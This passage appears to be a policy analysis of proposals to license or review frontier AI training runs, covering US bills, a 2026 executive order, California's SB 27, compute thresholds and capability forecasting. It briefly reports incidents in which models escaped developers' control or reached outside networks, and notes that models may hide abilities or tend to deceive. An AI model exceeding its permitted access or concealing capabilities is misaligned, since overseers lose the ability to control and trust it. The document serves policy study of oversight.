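The most important disagreement is about other countries. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the UN General Assembly the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argued instead in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control and that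 would strip every state of its sovereignty.

Writers on superintelligence disagree about whether the country that builds it first would control it. If it would, a country that bans the technology alone may give a rival a great advantage. If it would not, no country gains by building it first, and each has a reason to stop even if the others continue. Browne takes the second view, but every country would still be exposed to a system built elsewhere, so he wants an international prohibition. The American bill would direct the government to seek one and to use export controls in the meantime. The British draft would require ministers to hold international meetings at least twice a year.

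Someone can accept Browne's view of superintelligence without supporting the American pause. A run just above 10^25 operations may produce a useful model well short of superintelligence, and foreign developers could keep training such models while American companies waited. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs, but it could delay some large models that would help with medical research. The pause is easiest to defend as a way to keep developers from rushing towards superintelligence before a regulator exists. How much harm the pause does depends heavily on how long the department takes to open.

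Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban and wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable agreement. His position shows that people can fear superintelligence and want to limit it without agreeing that the United States should stop its own companies first.

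### After the November elections

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Republicans controlled Congress, and Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass. The November 2026 elections improved its chances. Wilkins wrote on November 11 that the bill was "gaining steam" among the incoming Democratic majority, and he named Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as another backer. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wanted a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda from the first day.

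Other Democrats have been less specific. Ted Lieu, one of the party's leaders in the House, criticised Republicans for letting the industry "run wild", but that criticism is also consistent with preferring a much milder law. Wilkins was unsure whether moderate Democrats would support the bill. Democrats were also preparing rules on data centres' electricity use and AI product liability, which will probably be easier to pass.

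The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They will then need enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The new majority can hold hearings and committee votes on the bill, but the pause and the charter are unlikely to become law while Trump is president unless he changes his mind.

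## Rules that check models before release instead

A government can check finished models before release instead of licensing training runs. Two Senate bills, a presidential order and a plan from OpenAI take this approach, and under each a developer could start a training run of any size without permission. They differ in who tests the model and what officials can do about a bad result.

### A power to forbid release

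Senator Mitt Romney of Utah introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024, with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to address only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill covered models available to people in the United States that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or designed for one of those five fields.

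The hypothetical company with 20,000 chips could have begun its run of slightly more than 10^26 operations without applying for official approval of its plan. Its duties during the run would have included following federal security standards to protect the weights and using approved methods to reduce the five risks while preparing data and training. It would also have had to report on how it was doing this, and the Office could have set up ways to check. Breaking these rules could have cost the company up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could have sued to enforce them.

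The Office's main power came after training:

1. The company tests the model with an evaluation that the Office has designed, and sends in the results.
2. The head of the Office decides whether to open a review, which must end within 90 days of the Office accepting the company's notice.
3. Reviewers use a standard rubric to judge whether the company has done enough to prevent dangerous outputs.
4. If it has not, the head of the Office can prohibit the release and must explain why.
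5. The company can ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, and each can take another 90 days.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. A company that lost the first review and used both remedies in turn might have waited about nine months for a final answer, a long time in an industry where models go out of date within a year or so.

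The evaluation would have compared what a person could do with each model to what they could do without access to any covered model. A new model could therefore fail even if it was no more dangerous than its competitors. This would stop standards from slipping a little with each release, but officials could also block a model when people could get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

The bill has two gaps. It forbids releasing a model that the Office has prohibited, but it does not expressly forbid releasing one while a review is under way. The Commerce Secretary could probably have fixed this with regulations on timing. The second gap is that using a model inside the company would not trigger a review, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. If employees do not count as "users in the United States", a model built only for internal research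 might not be covered at all, even by the security standards.

The bill would also have required owners to report the location of their data centres, but only those with a peak capacity above 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that capacity takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, five times as many as the hypothetical company has. The company could therefore have trained a covered model in a data centre that nobody had to report.

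Congress ended two weeks after Romney introduced the bill, and the bill expired with it.

### Testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had called for licences, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part and give the department whatever it asked for, including code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its system and would pay a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

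The Department of Energy would do its own tests, some of them classified. It would attack models with methods at least as good as those it expected real users to try, and give each developer a report on the risks it found. Romney's Office would have relied mainly on results supplied by the developer. The department would have better evidence than the Office but less power, because the bill doesn't let it forbid a release over a bad result. A company that took part fully could release its model the day after receiving an alarming report.

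The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill doesn't define when a developer has finished taking part. Officials could argue that a company is not complying until they finish their tests, for which the bill sets no deadline. The company could reply that it has already handed over everything officials requested. Either side might persuade a court, so a fixed testing period would make the bill clearer.

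This bill would not require a licence to start a run either, but it defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The department could therefore ask for details of a run, and perhaps for early weights, well before release. If it learned something alarming, it could recommend ways to contain the system or report to Congress, but it could not order the company to stop.

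The senators kept licensing as an option. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. It would also propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and develop options for dealing with superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Collecting evidence before deciding on licensing answers one criticism of the 2023 framework, that the government did not know what a licence should require. But several generations of models could come out while officials were still collecting that evidence.

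### The June order and "de facto" licensing

President Trump chose a voluntary arrangement. His order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as covered. Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

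The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing models. The government therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for a training licence or a compulsory release review, though the order does not prevent it from using other laws.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as the start of licensing in practice. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. Sam Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the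 "green light" for a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it.

Adam Conner, who wrote the article for the liberal think tank, concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime. He argues that together they do, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government. OpenAI's announcement is good evidence that the government influenced the timing of a release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had no choice. Companies also have ordinary reasons to cooperate with officials, and the article does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

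Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He mainly objects that outsiders don't know the rules. Without published standards, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened. But the administration was already in court with Anthropic over a separate attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a decision was motivated by security or by a grudge.

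He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Supporters of training licences have reason to want the same protections, since an official who can stop a run has more power over a company than one who can delay a launch.

All the steps Conner describes concern access to finished models. The administration did not stop anyone from training one.

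### An evaluator that cannot say no

OpenAI published a federal plan on the same day as Trump's order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analyzes the plan line by line. The plan would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

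Khan compares this to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure requirement. Publishing a bad result would embarrass a company and might help people who later sued it. Khan considers that combination workable for most harms. It is weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. The deadline would also make the check least effective when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, or funding it well enough to keep up.

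One argument for leaving the decision with the company is that a government that cannot block a model cannot use that power to punish a critic or demand changes to what the model says about politics, which are among the abuses Conner fears. Khan recognises this as a legitimate liberal value, but points out that it leaves the system with no firm way to stop a release. Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing modelled on aviation.

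The four measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Who tests the model | Can officials stop its release? | Rules before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | The developer, with the government's evaluation | Yes, for five kinds of risk | Standards for security and for reducing risks in training |
| S. 2938 (2025) | The Department of Energy | Only if the developer does not comply | Hand over materials on request |
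| June 2026 order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Not under the order | None |
| OpenAI's plan (2026) | CAISI | No | Security for weights, periodic outside assessments |

### What a finished model can show, and what comes too late

The best argument for waiting until release is that officials can test the model they are deciding about. They can check whether it can help design a pathogen by asking it to try, with the tools and post-training that customers would get. Before a training run, they have only a forecast and results from smaller models. A release review also interferes less, because a company whose model turns out to be harmless doesn't have to wait for permission to train it.

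Testing an existing model is still difficult. A developer can hide an ability, and Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors), two of the risks OpenAI most wants CAISI to study. A licensor would have the same problem with less evidence, because it would have to decide before there was a model to test.

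If a model is checked only after training, thieves or employees may get hold of it before anyone outside the company has judged it, and the review itself can make this period longer. Under Romney's bill, the hypothetical company might hold a finished and possibly dangerous model for 90 days while officials studied it. Its researchers could meanwhile use the model to help build the next one, because the bill restricted only outside access.

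No release review would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which has led to a lawsuit. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had not properly secured and monitored its models during tests. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks.

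OpenAI concedes in its plan that checks triggered by a release may not give the government enough visibility. The plan would require outside experts to periodically assess the security of model weights, powerful models used internally, and progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Supporters of release review can therefore address much of the early danger by adding rules such as security standards like those in Romney's bill, inspections, and a review before internal use. Together these would do most of what a training licence can do on good evidence. But a licence would require an official to be satisfied with the security before the run starts, whereas an inspector might arrive halfway through and find that the weights could already have been copied. A licence would also let a government refuse a run because of what the model might become, which matters most to people who want a ban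 on superintelligence.

### California's limit on computing

States have mostly required disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* explains that California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, as Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes. Disclosure gives officials and the public something to hold a company to, but the company does not need the state's approval for its plan.

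SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go much further without requiring approval of individual runs. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026, with Bonta as a sponsor. The largest developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the reports. The state would cap the share of computing a company could devote to recursive self-improvement, and require the company to wait before using a new model to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

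The office could also require that a minimum share of computing go to safety work. Before taking steps like these, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

The effect on a run would depend on how much computing the company had. Suppose the cap were 25%, for example, and the hypothetical company's run counted towards it. If the company owned only its 20,000 chips, it could use 5,000 of them, and its 117-day run would take 468 days. If it owned 80,000 chips, it could still use 20,000 and would lose no time. A cap on the share therefore slows a company only until it buys more chips, unless the office keeps lowering the cap. The company could also try to relabel research as customer service, which is why the independent checks matter.

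Accounts of the bill differ on what the cap would cover. Focal News describes a limit on work in which AI systems build more capable successors, while Data Governance Signal describes a limit on computing used to build more capable systems. Only the limit Data Governance Signal describes would clearly cover an ordinary training run planned by human engineers.

SB 27 would address internal use more directly than the federal release reviews, since its waiting period applies before a company uses a new model for AI research. Officials also wouldn't need to predict what each model will do. But a badly secured or reckless training run could go ahead as long as the company stayed within its cap. A training licence requirement would stop that run if the licensor did its job.

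Supporters argue that companies cannot slow down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said developers were neglecting basic safety practices because none was willing to fall behind (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Mowshowitz endorsed the bill and expected it to slow progress seriously, which he saw as its purpose. He said he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier because he would have feared that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively, but he now thought recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He also reported that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, liked other parts of the bill but worried about limits based on shares of computing.

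A milder companion bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 by adding embedded evaluators and lowering its threshold to 10^25 operations. Mowshowitz endorsed AB 1 more strongly than its companion and hoped it would pass in similar form.

He reads SB 27 as also allowing limits on how fast capabilities advance, and possibly absolute limits on capabilities. A company can obey a limit on computing by counting its chips. To obey a limit on capabilities, it would have to know before a run how much better the new model would be, or be ready to stop the run partway through.

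## Deciding which training runs need a licence

A licensing law needs a test that developers can use before starting a training run to determine whether they must apply for a licence. Most drafters have based the test on training compute, usually with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. That choice has become harder to defend as developers have learned to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, but every alternative also has faults.

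### Why drafters chose compute

A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, whereas a model's abilities appear only during training and its uses come later. The developer can also track the compute used during training, and officials can check the total against the hardware without knowing anything about the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also considers compute a useful proxy for capability.

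*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute only as a first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny through evaluations and risk assessments. If crossing the threshold just leads to further testing, a false alarm does little harm. Mistakes are more serious under a licensing scheme, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold must wait for permission, and a dangerous model below it gets no scrutiny before training.

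Checking the count against hardware also requires a convention about precision. Chips can do arithmetic with 16-bit numbers or, faster but less precisely, with 8-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, puts the speed-up at about two times on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times on the new Rubin generation. The hypothetical company's 20,000 chips would need 117 days for 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic but about 59 days in 8-bit. An official who knew the number of chips and days, but not the number format, could get the operation count wrong by a factor of two or more.

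### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

C / 6^t.

The last column below shows how many Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, a developer would need to finish the run in 117 days.

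| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 560 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 90 |

At this rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months. A legislature that set a threshold at 10^26 to catch a particular danger would then have to lower it to 10^25 to keep catching it.

The table probably overstates how fast small developers catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Someone training a small model would get less than the sixfold annual gain. If the gain were only threefold a year, the threshold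 would still erode, but more slowly, and the two-year figure would be 1.1 × 10^25 instead of 2.8 × 10^24.

Developers are buying more compute even as efficiency improves, so more of them will exceed any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator would have to handle a large number of models or raise its threshold over time.

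Because of these two trends, officials would have to lower the threshold to keep catching the same danger, but raise it to keep the number of applications manageable. The right choice depends on what the licence is for. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous because better models exist, so a licensor worried about pathogens should lower the threshold. A licensor worried mainly about the unknown abilities of the very largest models can let it rise, as Belfield expects, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

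### Claude models below 10^26

The best evidence of erosion so far comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, he wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. backslashN, citing a later clarification on social media, adds that the figure includes post-training. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

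A law requiring a licence for training runs above 10^26 operations would have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models without one. Those models also fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though some were among the most capable in the world.

Kaplan did not say which models stayed under the 10^26 threshold. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If they did, a licensing trigger at 10^26 would have covered the models that first reached a new level of ability but missed those close behind that used less compute. A licensor concerned only with unprecedented abilities could accept that, but one concerned with any model that can do serious harm could not. The statement also covers only one company, and others may use more compute for similar results.

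The threshold is also in dispute in Washington. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) covers an October post by David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump. He said that a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models and eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. By late November he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Most of the 2026 Claude models are within a factor of ten of 10^25, so the threshold is much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. His worry about smaller companies has more support, since Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that many developers will cross 10^25 within a few years.

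### What the count leaves out

Even an accurate count of training operations can miss much of what makes a model capable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sets out many of the problems.

One is post-training. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, people usually assumed that pre-training took about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of the total and expected its share to grow. Suppose the hypothetical company plans a pre-training run of 9 × 10^25 operations. If post-training takes 1% of the total, the total is 9.1 × 10^25 and the model needs no licence. If it takes 20%, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the company crosses the threshold after pre-training is over. A law that requires permission in advance would have to make developers count their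 planned post-training, and make them apply if they later decide to do more.

The drafters would also need rules for failed stretches of a run that engineers repeat from an earlier checkpoint, and for the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions can be answered, but they worry that different states would answer them differently, and that a company near the threshold would arrange its work to stay below it. Officials would then have to audit the company's training methods closely just to learn whether the law applied.

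Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives the new model some of the stronger one's abilities without repeating its training. Nesov guesses that a recent Claude Opus model may have learned partly from the larger Mythos. If a law doesn't count the stronger model's compute, a developer can get a licence for one large run and then make many capable models without further permission. The licensor could address that through conditions on the first licence, but those conditions would not bind a rival that collected the model's answers through its public interface. Counting the stronger model's compute towards every model that learned from it would be too broad, because small developers also use text from large models.

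Compute used after training can also make a model more capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, likened the reasoning method to a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Even if that comparison is generous, the amount of training compute doesn't show how long customers will let a model work on a problem, or how many copies they will run together. Changing the training threshold can't fix this, so a licensor would have to rely on later rules about use.

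Finally, developers can split a run into parts. The European Commission counts a developer's later training towards the same model, which stops one company from dividing a run into smaller ones, but two companies could still share the work. If one trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sold the weights to another, which added the same amount, neither run would cross 10^26, but the model's training would total 1.2 × 10^26. A law could count all the training behind a set of weights, whoever did it. Each developer would then need reliable records of the earlier training, and one that started from a downloaded model might not have them.

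### Thresholds based on money, capability or error

The simplest alternative to a compute threshold is a spending threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that it would reach far beyond the frontier as computing became cheaper, so legislators also required that the training compute cost at least $100 million. A spending threshold protects small developers, and the figure appears in budgets before a run begins. But as costs fall, it misses more and more dangerous models. CNAS, a defence policy think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model at a given level of capability falls roughly 1,000-fold in five years, which would bring a $100 million run down to about $100,000. A company that owns its chips could also dispute what a run cost, since it pays no rent for them.

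A capability threshold would target dangerous capabilities directly, and it would not go out of date when algorithms improved. Altman preferred this kind of threshold in 2023. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers do not agree on how to measure the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and that these properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer would also have a reason not to look for them. Because a training licence is decided before the run begins, the threshold would also have to be applied to a forecast of the model's capabilities.

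In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour. Pre-training loss, a measure somewhere between compute and capability, is a model's average error in predicting text, and it falls as the model improves. It falls whether a developer adds chips or finds a better algorithm, so a limit based on it, unlike a compute threshold, would not weaken as algorithms become more efficient.

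Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that using loss as a limit has drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code, so two models with equal loss could differ a good deal in what they can do. Because the developer can measure loss only once training is under way, it is also better suited to a licence condition, such as a duty to stop and report at a given level, than to deciding who must apply for a licence.

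### Letting a regulator move the line

Legislators could also leave the threshold to the licensor. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other metrics, and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill required a review every year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, though, a threshold reviewed annually would be up to six times too high by the next review. A statute could make the threshold fall automatically each month unless the licensor decided otherwise. It would then have to apply the threshold in force on the day a company filed its plan, so that a run did not become illegal while the chips were on order.

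Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that revising the compute threshold would be enough. If more of a model's ability comes from post-training and thinking time, training compute becomes a worse guide to that ability, however often officials adjust the threshold. That is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, though the table above suggests that a fixed threshold would be much worse than one officials can revise.

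### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration, and they take no position on what covered companies should have to do. They describe options ranging from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants, including site-specific operating licences.

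One argument against relying on rules about individual models is that they would not cover dangers that don't come from any particular model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build its own powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might also combine a capable agent with a weaker model that can provide information about biological weapons, creating a risk that neither model poses alone.

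Supporters of regulating the company rather than each model compare frontier developers to banks. Banks change their products often, and bad management can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs change more slowly, so regulators can approve them one at a time. Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and report separately before a decision likely to bring a large gain in capabilities.

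Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending trigger to need less frequent revision, because companies change more slowly than models. The list of leading companies may be fairly stable, but their budgets are not. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic may well have been below the sample threshold of $1 billion in 2023, but it is now far above it. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research and development took most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Its spending on R&D compute was therefore more than four times the threshold in six months, before counting salaries. The trigger would clearly cover today's largest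 developers, but if other companies increase their budgets as quickly, Congress would have to raise it to keep the list short.

A company could try to avoid the trigger by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. They worry more that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, which a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover, and they admit they have no very good answer. The efficiency figures make this problem more serious, because a capability that only a billion-dollar company can produce now may be within reach of a much smaller one two or three years later.

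A developer trigger also doesn't determine which of a company's many runs need permission, so the two kinds of trigger work better together. Spending could determine which developers are covered. These developers would have to apply before any run above a compute threshold, which the licensor could revise, and before any smaller run that used a substantially new method. A lower compute threshold for everyone else would catch an unusually large run by a newcomer. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider mixed triggers of this general kind worth exploring, although they think these would keep some of the faults of compute thresholds.

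California may go further than a developer trigger. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report in November 2026 recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Standards that apply to every company need no threshold, but a training licence does, because officials would otherwise have to approve every small run in the state.

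### Finding unlicensed runs

Wherever the threshold is set, some developers may start a run without applying for a licence. To detect these runs, a licensor would have to find the hardware and then work out what developers were running on it, and the second task is much harder.

Large clusters are difficult to hide. Twenty thousand H100 chips draw about 14 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, and somebody has to sell the chips, house them and supply the electricity. A licensor could require chip sellers and data centres to report large purchases and installations, then compare the reports with its list of licensed runs. Cloud companies could report any customer that rented enough chips for long enough to cross the threshold. To catch customers who spread a run over several providers, the licensor would have to collect the reports in one place and know which customers were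 connected.

The hardware gets harder to find as the threshold falls. After two years at the sixfold rate, a run that once needed 20,000 chips needs about 560. Those chips draw roughly 400 kilowatts, little enough for the site to pass for an ordinary commercial building. The reporting rule in Romney's bill would not cover either cluster, but ControlAI's compute licence would cover both because its threshold is much lower.

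The licensor also could not watch only the best-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest may be doing harmless work, but officials would need a way to check. Belfield's coded challenges to randomly chosen chips could show that a chip was busy, but not whether it was being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to job records or software that logged what each cluster ran to find that out, and companies would worry about exposing their secrets.

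Large developers could hide a training run most easily because they do so much legitimate computing. A run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million at the low end of Anderljung and colleagues' estimate, which is about 1% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. A licensor that monitored only a company's total chip use would probably not notice a run of that size.

Outside estimates of training compute are not accurate enough for deciding which runs need a licence. Before Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in their initial training. Afterwards he concluded that several were probably below 10^26. Although he follows these models closely, his guess for those several was too high by a factor of three or more, which put them on the wrong side of the 10^26 threshold.

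backslashN thought the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another commenter drew the narrower conclusion that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. By his guess, even with the latest improvements, matching the first version of Fable would still take about 10^26 operations. If that is right, anyone trying it in secret would still need thousands of chips, but only until algorithms improved again.

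Most of these methods also work only within a country's own borders. A country can monitor its own data centres and ask chip exporters where their products went, but it cannot inspect a foreign cluster without the host government's help.

Officials might discover an unlicensed model later, if its maker offered a product too good to be based on any of its licensed models, or if an employee reported it. Rewarding whistleblowers and setting a penalty large enough to wipe out the profit would make unlicensed runs less attractive. These measures would be least effective against a company that kept the model for its own research, since customers would never see it and only a few employees might know how it was trained.

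## What can be forecast before a model is trained

To approve or refuse a training run because of what the model might become, officials need a capability forecast. A useful forecast has four links:

1. Planned compute to prediction error: how well will the finished model predict text?
2. Prediction error to benchmark scores: how will it do on standard tests?
3. Benchmark scores to dangerous capability: could it help a novice make a pathogen, for instance?
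4. Dangerous capability to harm: will people get hurt as a result?

Researchers forecast the first link well and the second unevenly. The third and fourth links matter most to a licensor, but they depend on much besides the training run.

### Compute and prediction error

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that p was typically about 14%. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe the most widely used scaling law, which in simpler notation is

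L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of those terms, while a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The developer trains many small models, measures their loss and chooses the five constants that fit best.

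Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. If the developer makes the best choice, the law becomes

L = E + K / C^k, with k = ab / (a + b)

where C is training compute and K is another constant. If a and b were both 0.3, k would be 0.15, and ten times the compute would remove about 29% of the loss above the floor.

OpenAI used a formula of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula to models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute, and it predicted the loss "with high accuracy". OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began but used no results from the run. Outsiders could not repeat the calculation because the company did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, which a licensor would need.

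Marin, a project that trains language models in public, registered a forecast of the final loss before a run of 10^23 operations. According to the model page for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. If, for example, the final loss was 2.0, the floor 1.7 and k 0.15, a 0.2% miss would be equivalent to misjudging the run's compute by about 9%, which is very good by the standards of the later links.

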